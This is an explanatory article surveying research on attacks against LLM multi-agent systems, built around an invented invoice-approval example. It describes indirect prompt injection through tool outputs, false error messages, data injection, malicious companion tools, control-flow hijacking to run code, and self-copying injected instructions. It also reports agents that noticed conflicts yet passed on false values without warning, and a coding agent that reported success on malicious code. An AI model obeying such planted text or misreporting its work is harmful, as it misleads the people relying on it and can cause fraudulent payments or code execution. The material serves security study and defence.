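# Attacks on LLM multi-agent systems through one tool, one agent or one message channel

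## What is a multi-agent system, and where can an attacker get in?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. Developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop with standing instructions and a growing record of the task. An agent usually also has tools, such as a web search or a database query, and the model receives their results before the next step. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that use each other's outputs as inputs or contribute to one joint decision. Developers have built such systems to write software, analyse company filings and trade shares.

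Much of what these agents read comes from web pages, emails, database records and each other's messages. An attacker who controls only one tool's output, one agent's instructions or one message channel can sometimes change what the whole system decides.

Whether a system has one agent or several depends partly on the definition. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts each participant that others can address separately as an agent, even if the same model powers all of them. By this definition, an agent that plans, criticises and checks its own work is still one agent.

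### The agent loop

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in its general form. The agent's context is all the text that the model will receive. At the start it holds only the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The user's request goes in next, and the surrounding program sends the whole context to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the context and sends everything to the model again. The program repeats these steps until the model returns a final answer.

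In the notation of *IterInject* (2026), the context at step t is

c_t = (τ, a_1 … a_{t−1}, o_1 … o_{t−1})

where τ is the user's instruction, each a is an action (a tool call) and each o is an observation (what the tool returned). The next action depends on all of c_t. So if an attacker alters o_2, the altered text sits in c_3, c_4 and every later context, unless the developer trims the record. It can influence a step that comes long after the tool call that brought it in.

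The design goes back to *ReAct* (2022), a paper on getting a model to alternate between written reasoning, actions and observations. Only actions change anything outside the model or bring back an observation. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers on agent security, describes ReAct as the engineering blueprint for both research prototypes and commercial products.

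### How developers join agents

The most common arrangement has an orchestrator, an agent or ordinary program that splits up the task, assigns the parts to specialist agents and combines their results. Magentic-One, one of the targets in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), has an orchestrator that assigns file handling to one agent and writing and running code to two others. In those experiments, the attacker supplied only one malicious email per question.

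Agents can also form a chain, in which each one's output is the next one's input. In a debate, agents argue opposing sides, and then another agent or a program decides. In a vote, the answer with the most support wins. A system's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Real designs tend to mix these forms. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a trading system in which analyst agents read prices, news and social media, and a bullish and a bearish researcher debate the outlook under a facilitator. A trader then makes a proposal, and a risk manager makes the final decision to buy, sell or hold.

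Some specialists only check the work of other agents. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) distinguishes a verifier, which judges another agent's output without changing it, from a refiner, which rewrites it. An attacker who controls a refiner can therefore change text that uncompromised agents wrote.

Two open protocols now standardise many of these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, covers how agents communicate and coordinate across organisational boundaries. Its supporters include AWS, Microsoft and SAP (Linux Foundation, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*).

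### An invented example: the 48,000-dollar invoice

The following system is invented, but each part of it resembles parts of the systems above. A company receives an invoice for $48,000 and uses four agents to decide whether to pay it.

A retrieval agent fetches the supplier's record from a supplier database. The record lists three payment disputes. A risk agent reads the record and reports a score from 0 to 100, where higher means riskier. A compliance agent checks the invoice against the company's rules, such as requiring a purchase order, and objects if the invoice breaks one. The orchestrator approves payment if the score is under 40 and no agent objects.

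The true score is 62. The compliance agent finds no broken rule, so the refusal rests on the score alone.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A model receives its context as a single sequence of text. Markers in the text show where a tool output begins and ends, where one email stops and the next starts, and which words are a field's name and which are its content. Ordinary software reads these markers with a parser, which follows exact rules, but a language model has only learned what they usually mean. Choi and colleagues tested six models with text that imitated the markers of JSON, a common data format. The imitations were inexact, so a parser would have treated them as plain content, but they misled the models in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts.

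Nothing in the model enforces a boundary between what the developer wrote and what a stranger wrote. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions where a model will read them, causing it to depart from its task. *SPA* (2026) attributes the problem to instructions and data sharing one natural-language channel, and divides prompt injection into the usual two forms. In direct injection, the attacker submits the instructions straight to the model, typically in the user's prompt. In indirect injection, the instructions are in content that the agent reads while doing its task, such as an email, a file or a tool output.

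The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and borrows from SQL injection, in which a database executes text that its programmers meant as data. At first, people mostly had in mind a user who turns an application against its developer. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which somebody other than the user supplies the instructions. An attacker can put instructions on a web page that a search may later retrieve, or send them in an email that an automated assistant will process. A short first injection can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. In one test, text on a web page that the user could not see still affected the Bing Chat assistant reading the page in the browser's sidebar. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They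 demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat, code-completion tools and applications they built themselves, which showed that such attacks could work but not how often they would.

In a multi-agent system, the same weakness recurs wherever one agent passes text to another. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, conclude from their experiments that agents cannot reliably tell planted instructions from other agents' legitimate messages when both arrive through the same text channel. In a basic design, for example, an orchestrator can judge a report from its compliance agent only by the report's wording.

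### Three positions for an attacker

Results about attacks mean little without a statement of what the attacker could reach. Three positions cover most of the experiments.

The first entry point is one tool's output. In the weaker version of this attack, the attacker only writes something that the tool will fetch. *IterInject* assumes that the attacker controls one external source, such as an email body or a document, and can watch what the agent visibly does, but has no access to the system prompt, the user's request or the model's parameters. *AgentSecBench* (2026) likewise lets the attacker write retrieved content and tool outputs and puts the system prompt off limits. In the stronger version, described in *Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has taken over one agent's tool channels, reads every request the agent sends to its tools and every raw result, and can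 replace up to three results per run. This attacker still cannot see the messages between agents or any agent's internal state, so a forged result has to fit a conversation that the attacker cannot read. Yan and colleagues argue that crude injections often fail because later agents notice that something clashes with the rest of the context.

The second position is one agent's system prompt. An attacker who rewrites it compromises that agent, which then handles everything it receives under the attacker's instructions. Na and colleagues treat this attacker as an insider or a tampered component, with no access to model weights, tool servers, the orchestrator's internal state or the agents' reasoning. An attacker who can rewrite a prompt can normally read it too, but that access does not by itself reveal what happens in a run. The other agents, their tools and the messages they send each other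 stay unchanged. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the attacker alters a hidden template inside one remote agent but not the client agent that split up the user's request. Remote agents make this position more plausible. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that A2A does not describe what a vendor's agent does inside its own process, so a customer who relies on the protocol alone cannot see that agent's instructions.

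There is some evidence that an attacker's text has more influence when it arrives through a channel meant for instructions. In tests on a coding agent running GPT-5.4, *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that such text generally steered the agent more strongly than content planted in its working environment.

The third position is one message channel. In message tampering, the attacker sits on the path between two agents, for instance in the program that routes their messages, and reads and changes messages before they arrive. The attacker doesn't change either agent's instructions, model or tools, and sees only what the agents send over the channel. Hossain and colleagues list message injection and impersonation among the openings that appear once a system has several agents.

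Paul and Nandy compared points of entry within a single system, similar to the one in the invoice example. They built six agents to analyse financial documents, including an orchestrator, a retrieval agent and a compliance agent, and tried 14 kinds of injection 50 times each. Injections through tool outputs made an agent act outside its permitted scope in 43% of attempts, compared with 31% for injections in messages between agents and 19% for injections in the user's own input. For each kind of attack, they reported the highest rate among three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). The 31% figure covers harmful messages written by an agent in the system, not honest messages that an attacker edits in transit. An agent can also act outside its scope without changing the final decision.

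In the invoice system, each position offers a way from refusal to approval:

- One tool's output: the database returns a record without the three disputes, and the risk agent, working honestly, arrives at 31.
- One agent's system prompt: altered instructions make the risk agent ignore disputes, so it reads the true record and reports 31.
- One message channel: the risk agent reports 62, and the attacker changes the number to 31 before the orchestrator receives it.

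The orchestrator sees a score of 31 and no objection every time. It applies its rule correctly and pays.

### Planted instructions and false data

Security researchers call a tool's output spoofed when an attacker has forged or altered it. The spoofed output can contain an instruction or just false information, and the two behave quite differently.

Suppose the supplier's record contains a sentence telling whichever agent reads it to rate the supplier as low-risk. That sentence is a planted instruction. An agent that follows it is a hijacked agent, because it acts on the attacker's words even though its own system prompt is benign. If the record instead lacks the disputes, as in the list above, the agents have no planted instruction to obey or refuse, and they all do their jobs properly on a false premise.

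Choi and colleagues give the contrast a formal shape. Write I for the instructions, T for data that the agent has reason to rely on (the sender address that an email service fills in), U for data that anyone could have written (the body of the email) and A for the attacker's text, which always enters as part of U. An instruction injection succeeds when the model behaves as though A had been part of the instructions:

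LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

In what they call agent data injection, the model behaves as though A had been part of the reliable data:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

One of their examples is an email whose body imitates the start of a second email, which appears to come from someone else. The agent still does the task the user asked for, but uses the attacker's values instead of the real ones.

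An attacker can supply false data without forging any structure. *SPA* describes a case in which the run contains no instruction to do anything wrong. The agent carries out the exact sequence of actions the user intended, but the transfer goes to a bank account the attacker chose.

The difference between instruction injection and data injection is clearest when defences are on. Choi and colleagues found that, against recent defences for agents, instruction injection succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of attempts, while data injection succeeded in up to 50.0%. The 50.0% is a maximum and may not be typical. Still, a gap is to be expected, because these defences are meant to stop agents from treating data as instructions and do much less to stop them from treating untrusted data as trusted.

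In tests with GPT-4.1 models, two attacks on Na and colleagues' trading system worked about equally well. One replaced a tenth of the news articles with fabricated ones, and the other added directives to a tenth of the social-media posts. The fabricated news turned 21.8% of the decisions open to change into "sell" and 19.1% into "buy". The rates for the directives were 29.8% and 24.0%. The difference is not statistically significant, and the two attacks went through different analyst agents, so these results don't show that either attack is stronger.

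### Disruption and covert degradation

Attackers also have different goals. Overt disruption makes the system fail visibly, with a crash, an endless loop or an unusable answer. Covert degradation makes the results worse, or biases them in someone's favour, while each step still looks normal.

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues already listed both attacks on availability, which make a model useless to its user, and manipulated content, such as wrong summaries of documents or search results that leave out particular sources. They expected the models' confident tone, and users' readiness to rely on it, to help attacks with manipulated content succeed.

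Experiments do not always distinguish visible failures from wrong answers. Yan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the final outcome fails the task's criteria, so a compilation error counts as much as an incorrect answer. A programmer will notice a compilation error as soon as the code fails to build, but an incorrect answer may well go into use.

Na and colleagues use a measure that fits covert attacks better. They run the trading system on the same day with and without the attack, fix a target decision in advance, and compute

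attack success rate = (days on which the attack turns some other decision into the target) ÷ (days on which the clean decision is not the target)

The denominator excludes days when the system would have done what the attacker wanted anyway. Every success is a well-formed decision of the kind the system normally issues.

The invoice would qualify for such a test, since the clean run ends in refusal and the attacker wants approval. An attacker who wanted disruption could make the supplier database return gibberish. The risk agent would then produce no usable score, the payment would stall, and a clerk would eventually ask why. The forged record would give the clerk no reason to ask, because the log contains a score of 31, a compliance check without objections and an approval within the rules. To notice a problem, someone would need to know that the score should have been 62.

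## What happens when one tool returns a forged result?

Suppose the risk agent in the invoice example gets its risk score from a tool. The agent sends the tool the supplier's name, the tool calculates a score from the supplier's record, and the agent passes the score to the orchestrator. The tool's real output is 62, so the orchestrator should refuse to pay. An attacker who controls the output can attach an instruction to the 62, replace it with an error message, or change it to 34.

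If o is the honest output, x an instruction from the attacker and e an invented error message, the forged outputs are

o + x (the real result with an instruction attached)

e + x (a false error with an instruction attached)

o′ (a different result in the same form as o)

Each forged result enters the agent's context as an ordinary tool output. The attack works with o + x and e + x only if the model follows the instructions in x, whereas with o′ the model only has to continue its task.

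### An output that carries instructions

In indirect prompt injection through a tool, the agent gets the result it needs along with a sentence or two from the attacker. If the agent acts on the added text, the attacker has chosen its next tool call or what it reports. In the invoice example, the output would contain the true value, 62, and a request to rate the supplier as low-risk. If the risk agent obeyed, the log would still show the 62, and anyone who compared the tool output with the agent's report could see the mismatch.

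Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, tested nine models on attacks of this kind. They took recorded runs in which agents called web services, stopped each run partway, inserted an attack into the last tool response and let the agent continue. Over 200 test cases, attempts to extract the user's data succeeded 77.8% to 98.8% of the time, depending on the model. Attempts to replace the user's task succeeded 9.5% to 51.2% of the time, and attempts to change the content of the agent's answer succeeded 7.2% to 37.0% of the time.

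Attacks on the answer had the lowest peak success rate, but they matter most when an attacker wants to degrade an agent's answers unnoticed. With Qwen2.5 72B, they succeeded in 37.0% of cases, while task completion fell only from 62.7% to 62.5%. When the attacker instead tried to replace GPT-4o's task, completion fell from 78.2% to 49.4%, which a developer would probably notice.

In all three model families that Xiong and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model resisted task replacement better but was more likely to let the attacker alter its answer. They suggest that larger models allow these alterations more often because they follow instructions better and the attacks resemble ordinary user requests. Three pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend, though, and all nine models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

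### A false error message

In a false-error attack, the tool returns a fake error message with an instruction that the agent must supposedly follow before the tool will work. Agents routinely encounter real errors and should act on them, for example by correcting a wrongly formatted date and calling the tool again. The agent still has an unfinished task, so the attacker's instruction looks like a step towards finishing it.

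The scoring tool, for example, could report that it is out of service and direct the risk agent to a replacement. If the attacker also runs the replacement, that tool can return a score of 34.

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured false errors alongside other attacks on agents that use MCP, the protocol for connecting agents to tools. They built 2,000 test cases from 65 user tasks and 405 malicious tools, which they made by modifying real ones. The tools actually ran, and an attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's workspace in the way the attacker wanted, for instance by altering a file. Of the 12 attack types, five are single attacks and seven are combinations. The table gives the success rates of the single attacks across ten models.

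| Attack | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the tool's description | 20.21% | 0.00% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 66.89% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Tool asks for information it does not need | 76.50% | 36.25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 98.75% (GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Tool output impersonates the user | 45.69% | 0.33% (GPT-5) | 91.80% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| False error | 39.21% | 1.31% (GPT-5) | 85.25% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
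| Instruction in a retrieved document | 20.00% | 0.00% (five models) | 75.00% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

The success rate of false errors varied widely around the average, as they almost never worked against GPT-5 but usually worked against DeepSeek-V3.1. When Zhang and colleagues combined the false error with an instruction in the tool's description, the success rate against GPT-5 was 49.18%. The instruction alone achieved 48.85%, so the false error seems to have added almost nothing.

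The 39.21% figure also comes from a set-up that favoured the attacker, because the agent had no honest tool for the same job. In the combined attacks, which offered an honest tool alongside the malicious one, the agent first had to pick the malicious tool. False errors then succeeded in 14.62% of cases when the attacker relied on a similar name and in 30.38% when the malicious tool's description advertised it.

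Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions and using tools. Their results for GPT-5 don't fit this very well. GPT-5 completed 84.33% of user tasks under attack, the second-highest share, but its average attack success rate of 37.17% was below the overall average of 40.35%.

All the false errors in the benchmark contain an instruction. A bare error message seems much less useful to an attacker who wants a wrong decision. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies ordinary failures rather than attacks, and measures how often agents assert values that their tools did not return. This happened in at most 1.2% of cases after an openly reported server error or timeout, but in 30.2% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the agent's prompt, when the tool reported success but had redacted the value. An attacker could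 use a success report with no value to make the risk agent invent a score, but would have little control over which score it invented.

### A wrong value and nothing else

Now the tool simply returns 34, and the risk agent reports it. The score is under 40, so the orchestrator pays.

An instruction filter scans incoming text for signs that somebody is trying to direct the model, such as a command or a claim to speak for the user. The number 34 contains no such sign. It is also the correct output for many other suppliers, so a filter that blocked it here would have to block it for them too. The output is false only because it doesn't match this supplier's record, which the filter doesn't have. A format check would also miss the forgery, because 34 is a whole number between 0 and 100, as the tool's output should be.

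Some work on agent security excludes this case. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) defends against indirect prompt injection and assumes that retrieved content reaches the agent unaltered. Every forged tool response in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark carries an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) does include the case under "judgment manipulation", which covers content that steers an agent's reasoning without an explicit instruction.

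Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* planted false documents for agents to find while working on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that usually take several searches to answer. The researchers collected wrong answers that other models had given to 641 of the questions and had a model write a document supporting each answer. The agents ran on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B.

When the researchers put the document directly into the search results, about 80% of the agents' answers matched the false one exactly, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth made little difference. The agents also searched less and reported more confidence in their answers.

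A real attacker would have to get the document retrieved first. In a collection of more than 100,000 clean documents, with one planted document per question, the larger model gave the false answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy dropped from 21.9% to 9.0%. Since it was usually wrong even without an attack, some of the false answers probably replaced other wrong answers. The search method matched words, which favours documents written around the question, so the rate on the open web could be quite different. Still, when Salesforce planted three documents per question, each supporting a single fact from the question, the rate fell only to 18.5%.

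Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of false data so far in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models a web search, a code executor and a sub-agent that summarised documents. In each case they changed only the part of a correct tool output that mattered for the answer, then counted how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer. When the changes were plausible, it appeared on average 68.0% of the time for search, 40.1% for the sub-agent and 35.5% for the code executor.

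Agents were much more likely to repeat a false search result if it was plausible, meaning that it had once been true or was easy to confuse with the right answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. When the false result was unrelated to the right answer, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, agents still repeated it 12.6% of the time. With the code executor, agents repeated errors of up to 100% in 35.5% of cases and larger errors in 24.5%.

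An agent searches because it may not know the answer, and then it has little choice but to rely on the results, so these rates alone do not show that agents trust tools too much. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool. Plausible false outputs still replaced the right answer in 56.4% of cases for search, 26.8% for the sub-agent and 33.5% for the code executor. Stronger models did better, but on a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still gave up correct answers in 33.3% to 40.0% of cases.

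Six models adopted a false calculation result 40.2% of the time when it came from the code executor, but only 1.8% of the time when the same output came from the user. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools, so the source label alone may not explain the gap. There was no comparable gap for search results.

The agents often noticed some sign of the problem. Two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 87.9% to 96.0% of the runs where they then adopted a false calculation. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false search results or calculations warned the user. A risk agent could likewise note in its reasoning that 34 looks low for a supplier with three disputes and still report 34.

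Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, left the underlying data intact and changed only what the tool returned. In one example, an agent looking for the store with the highest revenue gets the right amount with the wrong store's name. Over 118 data-analysis tasks, a GPT model in three agent frameworks succeeded 92% to 99% of the time with unaltered outputs and 59% to 67% with altered ones. The drop understates the effect on agents that received false data, because in 14% to 26% of the attacked runs no altered output reached the agent.

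*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received honest tool outputs, misleading ones or none, and found that persistently misleading outputs could leave an agent worse off than if it had received none.

So far, few experiments falsify data without adding instructions, and most of them use a single agent. Yang and colleagues' sub-agent tests are an exception. In a harder version, the main agent had to use the sub-agent's report to answer questions about long documents, and it adopted the false claim 94.7% of the time. The fabricated news in Na and colleagues' trading system was also false data without added instructions. Tao and Yin cite a 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues on financial agents with manipulated tool data, in which asking the agents to verify their own work did not necessarily improve their recommendations. None of these studies deals with medical decisions.

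### How an attacker gets a bad tool called

An attacker who cannot alter an existing tool can publish a new one. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes public platforms where developers upload tools for others to install, one of which hosts more than 20,000. It also reports that existing scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. Once a user has installed a tool, the agent chooses it largely by its description. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) optimised a malicious tool's description and got agents to choose it over legitimate ones in up to 92.13% of attempts.

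A malicious tool can run alongside an honest tool and change its data without replacing it. Li, Cui and colleagues showed how in *Les Dissonances*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, and they call the falsification "cross-tool polluting".

In one version of the attack, the forged result becomes the input to a legitimate tool. A financial news tool, for example, may need a company's stock ticker rather than its name. The attacker publishes a helper tool that offers to look up tickers, and the agent calls it before the news tool. The helper can return the ticker of a different company, in which case the news tool works correctly but returns genuine news about the wrong firm. In one test run, the malicious tool substituted Nike for Netflix. Agents tended to call the helper even when the model could supply the ticker without it.

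In the other version, the malicious tool runs after the honest one. Li and colleagues built a tool described as validating financial data. The agent gives it the real stock price, and the tool returns a price 10% higher. A malicious tool in either position can also request information from earlier steps, such as the user's address, and send it to the attacker. Li and colleagues call this "cross-tool harvesting".

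To see how many real tools were vulnerable to this, Li and colleagues wrote a program that builds a malicious companion for a given tool and tries it on five tasks. They ran it on 66 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, popular frameworks for building agents. Agents called the malicious companion with 50 of the tools (75%), and it falsified data for 45 (68%). A tool counted toward either figure if the attack succeeded in at least one of the five tries. For half of the 45 tools, the falsification worked at least twice.

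In the invoice example, the attacker could offer a tool that checks whether risk scores have the right format. The legitimate scoring tool returns 62, the risk agent passes it to the checker, and the checker returns 34.

### What a second source would catch

Suppose the company requires a second score for every supplier and holds the payment if the two scores differ by more than 10 points. A credit agency with its own records gives this supplier 58, which is 24 points from the first score of 34, so the company holds the payment. A clerk then has to investigate, because the comparison shows that something is wrong but not which score is false.

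The second score helps only if the attacker's change doesn't affect it as well:

| What the attacker changed | Second source | Reported score | Second score | Payment held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score, from 62 to 34 | Credit agency with its own records | 34 | 58 | Yes |
| The score, from 62 to 34 | The same scoring tool, called again | 34 | 34 | No |
| The supplier's record | Another tool that reads the same record | 34 | 36 | No |
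| The score, from 43 to 38 | Credit agency with its own records | 38 | 45 | No |

In the last case, the second source is independent and roughly right. The attacker had to lower the score by only 5 points to get it under 40, and honest sources often differ by more than that.

*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an independent source helps catch errors in answers about company filings. The researchers changed one figure in the evidence that a model used to write its answer. Checking the answer against the same altered evidence caught 35% of the resulting errors, and checking it against the original passage caught 77%. With a reasoning model, the rates were 68% and 90%. The paper describes the test as an upper bound, and a company will not always have a second source that it knows to be correct.

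The researchers also saw the same kind of failure without an attacker. Their prototype, in which six agents answer financial questions, responded to a question about NVIDIA with sample figures for AMD. The built-in check passed the answer because it compared the numbers with the system's own notes and didn't verify which company the numbers belonged to.

Repeating the work helps when the new evidence is clean. In one test, Tao and Yin gave agents a second attempt after they had received false evidence. With clean evidence, the agents were right in 47 or 48 of 48 runs, depending on whether they reviewed their first attempt or started afresh. When the evidence was false again, they were not right in any run.

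An agent may still give the false answer after a fresh check, even if the check returns unaltered output. In a larger set of 1,572 runs, where later outputs could also be false, Tao and Yin found 101 in which the agent made a fresh check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of them, every relevant check had returned false data. In the other 23, at least one check had returned an unaltered output, although it may not have contained enough information to settle the question.

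The company's 10-point rule has the advantage of not leaving the choice between two conflicting scores to a model. When Yang and colleagues instructed six models to verify conflicting outputs with further tool calls, the adoption of false search results fell only from 75.4% to 70.0%. But the rule covers only the score. If the attacker picks a supplier with an honest score of 30 and changes the bank account in its record, the two scores agree and the company pays the attacker.

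## How does a planted instruction travel from one agent to the next?

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in the supplier's record, telling any agent that reads it to report the three payment disputes as settled. The retrieval agent follows the instruction and sends the risk agent a short summary saying the supplier has no open disputes. The risk agent receives only this summary, which looks like any other finding from the retrieval agent, and returns a score of 31.

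The attacker's text went in as an instruction but reached the risk agent as a statement of fact, so a filter that scans the agents' messages for instructions would have nothing to flag. A hijacked agent can also restate the text as an error report, which gives the next agent a problem to solve, or as a subtask for another agent. In each case, the next agent gets a message from within the system, with no sign that an outsider wrote the original.

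### How a message loses its source

Agents often pass on a summary instead of everything they have read, and the receiving agent usually cannot look up the original. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured what such summaries leave out. They wrote 36 scenarios in fields such as scheduling, customer support and medical administration. Each contained facts the next agent needed and short remarks about how to treat sensitive information. Some remarks limited who could see a fact or barred it from a report. Others recorded who had supplied a fact, or that nobody had confirmed it.

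A judge model scored how well each item survived the summary, from 0 (absent) to 1 (intact). The remarks averaged about 0.80 when the summarising model could write freely and about 0.57 when it was limited to 25 words, while the facts stayed near 1. The main models were GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B.

These tests had no attacker, and the averages combine all the kinds of remark, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents drop the source of a claim. But "according to an unknown website" is a similar short qualification, and a summary can seem complete without it.

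An agent can even lose track of its own earlier work. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, attacked a shopping system in which one agent saved a file containing the user's login tokens and then handed control back to another agent. The second agent later asked the first to upload the file to what was really the attacker's website. By then, the first agent's context no longer showed what the file contained, so the request looked like routine technical work.

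### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its rights for someone who lacks them. The term comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. The orchestrator in the invoice example could become a confused deputy because it can approve payments, which neither the attacker nor the retrieval agent can do, and it relies on what the other agents report.

Developers can give one agent access to the web and another the right to run code, so that no agent has both. This protects the system much less if the web agent can ask the code agent to run something. The security firm behind Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* built a small system with Google's Agent Development Kit to demonstrate the path:

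1. The user asks the orchestrator to summarise a web page.
2. The orchestrator gives the task to the web agent.
3. The web agent opens the page, which contains code and a request to have it run.
4. The web agent passes the code to the code agent.
5. The code agent runs it.

The attacker only needed to influence the web agent's message to another agent that already had permission to run code. The web agent itself never gained that permission. Trail of Bits showed that this attack is possible but did not measure how often it works.

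Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, call this control-flow hijacking. A system's control flow is the sequence of agents and actions that it goes through. In their notation, slightly simplified, a hijacked run looks like this:

A_1 → A_2 → … → A_n(d′) → the attacker's steps

Each A is an action by one of the agents, and d′ is the hostile document. Everything is normal until an agent reads d′.

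Triedman and colleagues distinguish the content that agents produce from the status reports, error messages and progress updates that determine what happens next. Their attack uses a false error message, like some of the tool attacks described earlier, but one agent receives the error and another acts on it. The first agent tries to read a file and gets a report that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The orchestrator treats this as a technical obstacle and assigns the job to the agent that can run code.

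### How often control-flow hijacking worked

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. With AutoGen, they tried three ways of deciding which agent acts next. The attack code would have given the attacker remote control of the user's computer, so they changed the code agent to record any attempt to run the code without running it.

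In the main test, a web page led the system to download a malicious file and run it. The table gives each model's success rates, with 60 runs per combination, and the results of two comparison tests on the same systems.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older injection texts | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% | 26% |
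| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | – | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 50% |

The paper reports averages of 45% to 64% across models. For four of the five systems, the reported average is lower than the simple mean of the rates in the table, so the individual rates are probably more reliable.

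The attack also worked when the agents took turns in a fixed order, without an orchestrator. Each agent could see part of what the others had done, which was apparently enough. The delivery method mattered more than whether there was an orchestrator. When the page itself contained both the false error and the malicious code, the three AutoGen systems ran the code only 19% to 22% of the time on average.

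In the direct-request test, where the user openly asked the system to do something malicious, GPT-4o refused 72% of the requests and never ran the code. Yet it ran the code in 58% to 90% of the web attacks. A model's refusal of harmful requests from its user is therefore poor evidence that a system built on it will be safe. Part of the difference may be that the direct request made the harm obvious, while the web attack presented the code as a step towards reading a file.

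The other comparison tested the false errors against three injection texts from earlier research. The older texts almost never worked, and the false errors worked far better. Triedman and colleagues conclude that they have found a new weakness in multi-agent systems. But both were tested on multi-agent systems, so the comparison cannot show whether a single agent with the same tools would have been safer.

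In some runs, an agent recognised the danger but this did not stop the attack. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings into the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the code, but the file-reading agent then wrote its own version with a comment warning against running it, and the code agent ran it.

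Protecting each agent separately may not solve this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines agents protected by CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes an agent's steps as a program so that text the agent reads later cannot add new ones. In one attack on three such agents, the programs of the orchestrator and the database agent stayed the same, but the notification agent's program gained a step that emailed applicants' data to the attacker. Presumably, the attacker had already influenced the task from which the notification agent built its program. CaMeL blocked some other attacks, in which the attacker had to take over an individual agent's steps.

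### Instructions that copy themselves

An instruction that has to pass through four or five agents may be lost when one of them summarizes the text. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, avoided this by making each agent copy the instruction into its output. Their planted text had four parts: an instruction to drop the original task, jobs for each agent according to its role, a running note of the data collected so far, and an instruction to reproduce the whole text for the next agent. The last agent left out the copy, so the user saw only the result.

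Lee and Tiwari tested chains of agents in which the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page and later agents had roles such as summariser, editor and writer. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the self-copying text with a simpler request that the first agent relay an instruction once.

When every agent could see the full message history, having agents copy the planted instruction increased the success of scams, malware links and manipulated content by 13.92% with GPT-4o and 209% with GPT-3.5. Copying also helped data theft in systems of three agents, but in larger systems a simpler instruction without copying did 8.48% better on average. Data theft required the agents to retrieve the data, pass it on and write code to send it out, and reproducing a long text at every step probably interfered with those tasks.

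Self-copying mattered more when each agent saw only part of the history. The simpler text then had difficulty getting past the second agent. The self-copying text got further, but its success rate was about 20% lower than with a shared history because the chain ended if any agent failed to copy it.

Lee and Tiwari also tried putting the sending agent's name in front of every message. On its own, this reduced attack success by only 5%. The name identifies the last sender, which is usually an honest agent. In the invoice example, the risk agent would correctly learn that the summary came from the retrieval agent, but that wouldn't help stop the attack.

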